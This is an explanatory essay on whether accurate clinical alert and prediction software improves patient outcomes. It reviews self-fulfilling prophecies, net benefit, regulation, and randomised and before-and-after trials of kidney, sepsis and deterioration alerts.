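A prediction model can also stay accurate, or even become more accurate, when its use harms patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. If doctors treat a patient less because the software predicts a bad outcome, the patient does worse, which makes the prediction look right.

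Suppose a unit has 200 patients, and software divides them into 100 at high risk of death and 100 at low risk. When staff don't see the predictions, 40 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die. The table shows three ways using the software could change these numbers.

| What staff do | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | All deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not see the predictions | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.62 |
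| They give high-risk patients less treatment, thinking it futile | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| They reach high-risk patients sooner | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.57 |
| They check low-risk patients less | 40 | 30 | 70 | 0.55 |

In the second row, 20 more patients die and the AUROC rises, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would think the software had improved. In the last two rows, which matter more for alarms, the AUROC falls. It falls when software helps staff save ten high-risk patients, because the deaths it correctly predicted no longer happen. It falls by almost the same amount when ten low-risk patients die because staff trusted their low scores. A change in accuracy after installation therefore doesn't show whether patients are better off.

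A hospital could notice the harm in the second row by checking *calibration*, or whether predicted risks match what happens. The software predicted a 40 per cent risk of death for the high-risk patients, but 60 per cent died. The hospital might then update the software to predict 60 per cent, which would give doctors more reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, if the software's predictions are well calibrated both before and after doctors start using them, the software has not changed outcomes and so has not been useful for decisions.

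### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether catching more events is worth the extra false alarms. *Net benefit*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, combines the two in one number:

$$Net\ benefit = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *TP* is the number of events for which the alarm sounds, *FP* is the number of false alarms, *n* is the number of patient-hours, and *p* is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. A clinician who would go to a patient at 10 per cent risk, but not at a lower risk, accepts nine unnecessary visits for each event found. Each false alarm therefore offsets one-ninth of a caught event.

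With *p* at 10 per cent, the alarm from the first section's example has a net benefit of 0.009 − 0.099/9 = −0.002 at 90 per cent specificity and +0.008 at 99 per cent. Never responding to anyone has a net benefit of zero, so using the alarm would be worse than never responding at 90 per cent specificity and better at 99 per cent.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If a missed event is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary check, *p* is 0.5 per cent, and the two alarms score 0.0085 and 0.0090. The more specific alarm has almost no advantage left, though both alarms still beat checking every patient every hour, which scores 0.0050.

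The formula also assumes that staff respond the same way to both alarms. It counts every true alarm as an event found and every event without an alarm as missed, as if *c* were 1 and *v* were 0 for both. A hospital can use the difference between the two scores to see how much that assumption matters.

At a *p* of 10 per cent, removing the 89 false alarms is worth as much as catching 9.9 of the 10 events, because this threshold treats a missed emergency as only nine times as bad as a wasted visit. Almost no drop in checking could outweigh that benefit. At 0.5 per cent, removing the same 89 false alarms is worth only 0.45 events. The quieter alarm would lose its advantage if it led nurses to miss one more event in every 2,200 patient-hours, during which about 22 events occur. A calculation that leaves out staff behaviour is therefore less conclusive when the emergencies are more serious.

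### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must, among other things, let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations themselves, and it must not analyse signals such as heart traces. Alarm filters and the Hypotension Prediction Index analyse signals, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

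The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support classified software as a medical device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sends an alert. According to the guidance, automation bias grows when people must act quickly, because they have too little time to consider other information. The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, but the agency could not change the law, which does not extend the exemption for decision support software to signal analysis.

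The FDA's rule for the type of device that includes the Hypotension Prediction Index requires the maker to test the software on independent data, compare its output with an accepted reference in representative patients, and assess how well people can use it. Testing in representative patients partly addresses the critics' complaint about selection. The rule doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better, or any measurement of whether staff check patients less.

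The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias. The high-risk category includes medical devices that need outside approval, but as of October 2026 these duties do not yet apply to these devices.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since neither mistrust of the tool nor a course on AI reliably protected clinicians in the experiments described earlier. The Act also describes the bias as relying too much on a system's output, but a nurse who stops visiting a quiet patient is relying on the absence of an alarm. A maker could comply by warning about automation bias in the instructions and training, without measuring how often staff find the emergencies its software misses.

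## Trials and before-and-after studies that measured patient outcomes

Hospitals can test an alert the way they test a drug, by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it and counting how many in each group die or get worse. Apart from the alert, the groups then differ only by chance. The results also reflect factors that accuracy studies leave out, including how staff respond to the alert and whether the treatment they give helps the patient.

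### A kidney alert that was almost always right

In acute kidney injury, the kidneys suddenly become worse at clearing waste from the blood. Patients feel nothing at first, and doctors often miss it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert for the condition on 6,030 adults in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. About a third of the patients were in intensive care.

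The software tracked creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It used the standard definition of the condition, a rise of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours or to one and a half times the lowest value of the past week. When someone who could write orders opened an affected patient's record, the software randomly assigned the patient to the alert or to usual care. In the alert group, the pop-up appeared each time such a person opened the record, until they clicked to agree or disagree, which silenced it for them for 48 hours.

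The alert was almost never wrong, because it only applied the condition's definition to a blood test. Corrected laboratory results showed that eleven patients did not have the condition, so the positive predictive value was about 99.8 per cent.

Yet 21.3 per cent of patients with the alert died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9 per cent of patients without it. In each group, 8.9 per cent died. The results were similar for patients in intensive care and elsewhere.

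Doctors noticed the alert. Within a day they had ordered a fluid drip for 38.4 per cent of patients in the alert group and 34.8 per cent of the others, and urine tests for 17.0 and 14.9 per cent. They recorded the diagnosis for 70 per cent of patients with the alert and 63 per cent without it, but called in a kidney specialist equally often in both groups. The alert offered a menu of low-risk tests but no advice about the particular patient, and no treatment reliably reverses kidney injury in general, so doctors who learned of the condition sooner had little extra to offer.

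### More deaths in two hospitals

The overall result combines hospitals with very different results. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 per cent of patients with the alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6 per cent of those without it. If the alert had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in 1,000 (P = 0.003).

The number of deaths involved is small. At the usual-care death rate, about 32 of the 379 alert patients in these two small hospitals would have died, but 59 did, or 27 more. The same calculation for the four large teaching hospitals gives about 27 fewer deaths with the alert than expected. If the alert caused the extra deaths in the small hospitals, it may also have prevented about as many in the teaching hospitals, although the teaching hospitals' result alone could easily be chance (P = 0.18).

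Chance is also a more likely explanation than it would appear from the P value of 0.003, for two reasons. Wilson and colleagues had planned to test whether the effect differed among the six hospitals, and that test gave a borderline result (P = 0.05). They divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways. Adjusting for differences between the patients at the start also reduced the estimated increase in the risk of death from 82 to 58 per cent.

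Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation. The usual-care group's death rate of 8.6 per cent was not unusually low, because the rate after kidney injury in the two non-teaching hospitals had been the same two years before the trial. In an earlier trial at a different hospital, slightly more patients died with an alert than without one (7.7 against 7.1 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.58).

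The researchers could not find the cause of the deaths. Extra fluid can overload a sick patient's heart and lungs, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths. Neither did the drugs patients received, the kind of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts, which they used to test for alert fatigue. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted doctors from more important care or led them to act for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes. They call this a hypothesis and say it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

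The trial did not measure complacency, and its design would have hidden it. Each doctor looked after some patients with the pop-up and some without. A doctor who had learned to expect the pop-up might have taken its absence as a sign of healthy kidneys. Any patients harmed by that mistake would have been in the usual-care group, making the alert look better than it was. The stable death rates from before the trial give no sign that this happened, but they are a crude check.

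The trial also shows how such harm can escape notice. An outside board reviewed safety four times during the trial but did not examine the hospitals separately. The hospitals had not asked patients for consent because everyone involved assumed an informational alert carried minimal risk.

### Telling doctors which drug to stop

The same group then tested a more specific alert, which prompted doctors to stop drugs that may worsen kidney injury. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury in four hospitals. All were taking at least one of anti-inflammatory painkillers, one class of blood pressure drugs, and stomach-acid reducers.

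Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within a day for 61.1 per cent of patients with the alert and 55.9 per cent without it. Death, dialysis or worsening injury occurred in 23.1 per cent of patients with the alert and 25.3 per cent without it. The difference favours the alert but could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and the estimate is compatible with a range from a 17 per cent lower risk to a 1 per cent higher one.

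Patients on stomach-acid drugs seemed to benefit most: 27 per cent had bad outcomes with the alert, compared with 31 per cent without it. But the alert led doctors to stop these drugs in only about 5 more patients per 100. Stopping the drugs could explain the whole benefit only if four of every five extra stops prevented a bad outcome. Wilson and colleagues estimated that stopping the drugs accounted for about a tenth of the effect. The rest could come from other care that the alert prompted, or from chance. This surprising benefit in a subgroup deserves as much suspicion as the surprising harm in the earlier trial.

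Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a kidney injury alert combined with a *care bundle*, a set of recommended treatment steps, in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients at a Chinese hospital, reported in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. Staff diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients' kidneys recovered no better.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients with alerts were no less likely to die, though their kidney injury was less likely to get worse. They were also more likely to receive dialysis, which can save a patient's life but is invasive, so the increase is good only if those patients needed it.

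### An alert that doctors obeyed

Kidney alerts changed care only slightly. Strom and colleagues (2010), at the University of Pennsylvania, tested an alert that doctors found much harder to ignore. It was about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

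In the trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" or to the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. The nearly hard stop blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. After 57.2 per cent of the alerts in the hard-stop group, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5 per cent in the other group.

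The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients had gone without a drug they needed, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that giving anyone the usual system would be unethical.

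The alert was correct that the two drugs interact dangerously, but it could not identify patients who needed both anyway, such as some people with HIV. Clinicians in the hard-stop group complied with 111 alerts, and about one treatment was delayed for every 28 alerts they followed. The trial had too few alerts to show whether the hard stop also prevented serious bleeding, so it is unclear whether patients were better or worse off overall.

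*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, describes a similar problem with an alert meant to shorten the course of preventive antibiotics around heart surgery. Surgical wound infections increased after a hospital introduced the alert. Most of the reviewed studies that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit, so these cases are exceptions.

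Both cases have a high *c* in the formula for *D*. The formula counts an event as caught when staff act, which is a reasonable shortcut when a patient has stopped breathing. But acting on a drug interaction alert can itself do harm, and pressing staff to comply makes that harm more likely.

### Sepsis alerts in intensive care

Two trials at Vanderbilt University Hospital in Tennessee tested sepsis alerts on ICU patients. *Randomized Trial of Automated, Electronic Monitoring to Facilitate Early Detection of Sepsis* (Hooper, Weavind and colleagues, 2012) used software that checked for signs of widespread inflammation, defined as at least two abnormal results among temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count, including at least one of temperature or white cell count. For 220 patients, the software sent a text message to the doctor's pager and prompted the doctor to say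 whether the patient had sepsis. For another 222, it recorded when the criteria were met but sent no alert.

Doctors answered 84 per cent of the initial messages, and half of their assessments came within about 54 minutes. But patients who received new antibiotics got them after a median of 6.0 hours with the alert and 6.1 hours without it, and the two groups got similar amounts of fluid. Fourteen per cent of patients died with the alert and 10 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.29). The trial was too small to rule out harm, because its results are compatible with anything from about two fewer to ten more deaths per 100 patients with the alert.

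Doctors responded to the alerts, so alarm fatigue doesn't explain this failure. In most cases they already suspected sepsis. About half of all patients were on antibiotics when the software flagged them, and half of the alerts came within two hours of admission to the unit. Only 28 of the 220 patients in the alert group had sepsis and were not yet on antibiotics. Even if earlier treatment had cut their risk of death by ten percentage points, it would have saved about three people. The software also used the nurses' entries in the record instead of data from the live monitors, so it often had less information than the nurse who had just made them.

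Hooper and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99 per cent, a positive predictive value of 41 per cent and a specificity of 82 per cent, but the specificity doesn't match their own counts. Of the 320 patients without sepsis, the software flagged 262 and did not flag 58, so the specificity was about 18 per cent, and the reported 82 per cent is the share wrongly flagged. The alert therefore did little to distinguish patients with sepsis from others in intensive care.

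Semler, who had worked on that trial, led the next one, *An Electronic Tool for the Evaluation and Treatment of Sepsis* (2015), which enrolled 407 patients with sepsis in a medical and a surgical ICU. The hospital already had sepsis alerts. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the researchers also gave doctors and nurse practitioners an electronic tool for evaluating and treating sepsis. The tool did not reliably improve adherence to treatment guidelines or patients' outcomes.

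A small trial in two ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco had a very different result. From December 2016 to February 2017, the hospital's existing rule-based detector covered all 142 patients. Software trained on past patients' records to predict severe sepsis also monitored 67 of them. When its score passed a threshold, the nurse in charge got a phone call. Six of the 67 died (9 per cent), compared with 16 of the other 75 (21 per cent). Patients with the extra software got antibiotics 2.8 hours earlier on average.

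The result is hard to accept at face value. At the other group's death rate, about 14 of the 67 patients would have died, so the software would have saved eight. Only 31 of the 67 received antibiotics, so getting the drugs sooner would have had to save more than a quarter of those treated. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only evidence that the software helps. Under the usual two-sided test, the trial's main finding, that patients left hospital sooner, would have a P value of about 0.08. The trial is a good reason to run a larger one, but it is weak evidence that such software saves lives.

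### Trials in which fewer patients died

Stronger evidence of benefit comes from newborn intensive care. Changes in a premature baby's heartbeat pattern can warn of an infection. Moorman and colleagues (2011) ran a trial of very low birth weight babies in nine hospitals, described in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival*. All the babies had ordinary monitoring, and half also had a display that showed a score based on these heartbeat patterns. The researchers did not tell staff what to do about a high score.

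Within 120 days, 8.1 per cent of the babies with the display died, compared with 10.2 per cent of those without it. That is about one death avoided for every 48 babies monitored, although the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.04). The manufacturer supplied the monitors for the trial.

The same nurses probably looked after babies with and without the display, but this was less of a problem than in the kidney trials. A nurse can see that a baby has no display, but when no pop-up appears, staff can't tell whether the software withheld it or had nothing to report.

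Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising whole wards instead of patients. The comparison then includes any harm caused by staff becoming less watchful, both to patients for whom the alert stays silent and to those with conditions it doesn't cover. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for such a trial, SCREEN, on general wards in Saudi Arabia. In its *stepped-wedge* design, all the wards start without the alert and switch it on in groups, in random order. Comparing wards in the same month separates the alert's effect from other changes over time.

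SCREEN used a simple rule, qSOFA, which looks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the main measure was death in hospital from any cause within 90 days. Fewer patients died when the alert was on. Since the measure included every cause of death, the benefit outweighed any harm from staff watching less closely for other problems.

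The CONCERN trial, by Rossetti and colleagues, also randomised hospital units. It covered 74 units and about 60,000 admissions, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch. The trial's software calculates a patient's risk from what nurses write in the record and displays it there without sounding an alarm. In units with the software, 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 per cent in the other units, which is one fewer death for every 250 admissions.

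A fall of two-fifths is surprisingly large for a risk display. The researchers randomised only 74 units, so the groups could differ by chance more than if patients had been randomised individually. The size of the benefit may therefore be less certain than its direction.

CONCERN could cause less complacency than other software. Its input is the record of nurses' own checks, so it may mainly alert doctors to nurses' worries that they would otherwise not hear about. It would then make independent checking more effective instead of replacing it. But if nurses came to trust the software and checked less, they would also write less, and its scores could drop for lack of data, much as BEACON's were lower without a recent lactate test.

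### Before-and-after studies

A hospital that can't run a trial can compare patients before and after it installs an alert. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of this kind that Nahass and colleagues reported in 2026 from 11 New Jersey hospitals. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the company behind the Epic Sepsis Model. The index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and, when a patient reaches the highest category, notifies a *rapid-response team*, a group with critical care skills that goes to deteriorating patients on the wards.

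Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent after the hospitals introduced the system. The share of high-risk hospital stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. O'Mahony, one of the senior researchers, credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself. The programme also included staff training and several years of adjusting the alerts.

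After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death fell by 18 per cent. The unadjusted figures work out to a 24 per cent fall, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from measured differences between the earlier and later patients. Unmeasured differences may account for more. The adjusted result still amounts to about 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, with 12 extra team calls. If the extra calls alone prevented those deaths, one in four would have had to save a life. Earlier calls to patients the team would have visited anyway could explain part of the reduction, and so could the training.

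The hospitals may also have identified more patients as high-risk after they introduced the alert. Suppose 100 patients counted as high-risk before and 23 of them died. If closer attention to vital signs added 24 patients who were never in much danger, the death rate would drop to 18.6 per cent without anyone being saved. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* describes a before-and-after study in which an emergency department introduced a sepsis alert and later a sepsis response team. The odds of death were 29 per cent lower in the final phase than before the alert, but staff were also identifying sepsis patients with milder abnormalities. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only as far as the patient records allowed.

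The second Yale kidney trial shows how a comparison over time can mislead. In an earlier group of similar patients, 16.8 per cent had died, needed dialysis or got worse. During the trial, which took place in the COVID-19 pandemic, the figure was 23.1 per cent with the alert and 25.3 per cent without it. A before-and-after comparison alone would have suggested that the alert raised bad outcomes by more than a third.

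*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested an idea similar to the New Jersey one on eight medical wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. Software sent alerts to the rapid-response team for some patients and hid them for others. Of the patients whose alerts the team received, 17.8 per cent moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2 per cent of those whose alerts were hidden. The trial had only 571 patients, so it could have missed a fall or rise of about six percentage points.

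Studies of two sepsis alert systems have related weaknesses. Fewer patients with sepsis died after two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego switched on COMPOSER, but this was again a before-and-after comparison. The developers of TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins, found that patients were more likely to survive if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than if it went unconfirmed for longer. But clinicians probably confirm alerts sooner when the ward is quiet and the diagnosis is obvious, and those patients might do better even without the software.

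*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death with alerts. Pooling reduces chance error but can't remove a bias that the studies share. The result is also weak evidence about intensive care, because emergency department staff may be seeing the patient for the first time.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a *regression discontinuity* design to study alerts based on the Epic index on four general medical wards. Patients who score just above and just below the alert threshold are almost identical, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert, which led nurses and doctors to meet about the patient. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*,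 a 2026 review, the alert lowered the share of patients at the threshold who needed an escalation in care, such as a rapid-response call or a move to intensive care, by 10.4 percentage points.

This design avoids bias from changes over time, but complacency can still bias it. Patients just below the threshold were on the same wards, under staff who knew that the software was monitoring patients. If staff neglected them because no alert had appeared, more of them would have deteriorated, and the study would have counted the difference as a benefit of the alert. The measure is also ambiguous. In New Jersey, more calls to the rapid-response team were a sign that the alert was working, while on these four wards the sign was fewer escalations.

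### Is it the accuracy or the response?

The table compares the main studies. Unless it says otherwise, the results give the figure with the alert first and without it second.

| Setting | Alert | Who responded | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six US hospitals, 2021 | Kidney injury | Doctors and others who write orders | Slightly more fluids and tests | Death, dialysis or worsening: 21.3% v 20.9% |
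| Four US hospitals, 2023 | Kidney injury, with a drug to stop | The same | Drugs stopped: 61.1% v 55.9% | Death, dialysis or worsening: 23.1% v 25.3% |
| Two Philadelphia hospitals, 2010 | Block on a dangerous drug pair | Prescribers | Drug not reordered: 57.2% v 13.5% | Trial stopped after four delayed treatments |
| One ICU, 2012 | Signs of inflammation | Doctors | No earlier antibiotics | Deaths: 14% v 10% |
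| Two ICUs, 2015 | Treatment tool added to sepsis alerts | Doctors and nurse practitioners | No reliable change in treatment | No reliable change in outcomes |
| Two ICUs, 2016–17 | Predicted severe sepsis | Nurse in charge | Antibiotics 2.8 hours earlier | Deaths: 9% v 21%, only 142 patients |
| Newborn units in nine hospitals, 2011 | Heart-rate score on a display | Staff on the unit | Left to staff | Deaths: 8.1% v 10.2% |
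| General wards (SCREEN) | Simple sepsis rule | Ward staff | Assessment for sepsis | Fewer deaths |
| 74 hospital units (CONCERN) | Risk shown from nurses' notes | Doctors and nurses | Left to staff | Deaths: 0.55% v 0.95% |
| Eight medical wards | Deterioration | Rapid-response team | Alerts sent to the team | Moved to ICU: 17.8% v 18.2% |
| 11 hospitals, before and after, 2026 | Deterioration | Rapid-response team | Team called: 37.5% after, 25.3% before | Deaths: 18.6% after, 23.1% before |

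The alerts that helped were not consistently more accurate than those that didn't. The first kidney alert was right 99.8 per cent of the time but had no overall benefit, while SCREEN's simple rule was followed by fewer deaths. More sophisticated software doesn't guarantee better results either. An alert based on two machine-learning models barely changed the rate of early sepsis treatment (39.0 against 38.9 per cent) in a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues, which the 2026 review summarises. *Development implementation and impact of an automated early warning and response system* (2014) describes a system that flagged only 16 per cent of the patients who went on to die, move to intensive care or need a rapid-response team. Early sepsis care still increased after the hospitals introduced it, though the fall in deaths from sepsis could have been due to chance.

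The strength of clinicians' response also doesn't distinguish the alerts that helped patients from those that didn't. Clinicians responded most to the Pennsylvania hard stop, but the review board ended that trial. In China, staff gave more treatment in response to the kidney alert, but patients were no better off.

An alert helps a patient only if it gives staff new information, they act on it, and the action works. In Hooper's ICU the information was rarely new. For kidney injury the action mostly didn't help, and for the drug pair it was sometimes wrong. Alerts for infection in premature babies meet these conditions better, because the signs are hard to see and antibiotics treat the infection. The same conditions would also explain why the clearest benefits for adults come from general wards, where nurses see each patient less often. Intensive care staff already watch patients closely,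 so an alert adds less, and a lapse in their attention would do more harm.

This explanation fits the results, but the studies can't prove it, since they differ in patients, illnesses, software and staff. A few trials changed only one of these links. Semler's trial kept the sepsis alerts and added help with the response. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* describes a trial in a 54-bed ICU at the Mayo Clinic in Florida that randomised how sepsis alerts reached clinicians who had an iPhone or iPad, without changing the alerts' accuracy.

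### The trial that nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned ICU patients or units to a more or a less accurate version of the same alarm and then counted deaths or missed emergencies. The San Francisco sepsis trial came closest. On the trial's own patients, the new software was much more accurate than the simple inflammation criteria. But patients in the software group kept the old detector as well, so the trial can't separate the effect of better accuracy from the effect of extra alerts and phone calls. An ICU that replaces its alarms with more accurate ones instead gives staff fewer interruptions.

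The evidence on alarm load is in nearly the same position. The oxygen-alarm trial that Drew and colleagues were finishing in San Francisco in 2014 would be an exception, since it randomised the alarm limit and delay. The hospital projects that cut alarms compared one period with another and mostly did not measure patient outcomes. Reviews of trials don't fill the gap, because they make a different comparison. *Automated monitoring compared to standard care for the early detection of sepsis* (Warttig, Alderson and colleagues, 2018) was designed to compare automated monitoring of critically ill patients with standard care, not a better monitor with a worse one.

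Such a trial would have to randomise whole units, because a nurse's trust in the alarm at one bed carries over to identical alarms at other beds. It would also have to be large. Suppose 12 per cent of patients die, as in Hooper's ICU, and a better alarm cuts that to 10.8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 22,000 patients, as many as 13 units of that size admit in a year. In practice they would need more, since patients on the same unit share staff and tend to have similar outcomes. Detecting an equally large increase in deaths would take a similar number of patients.
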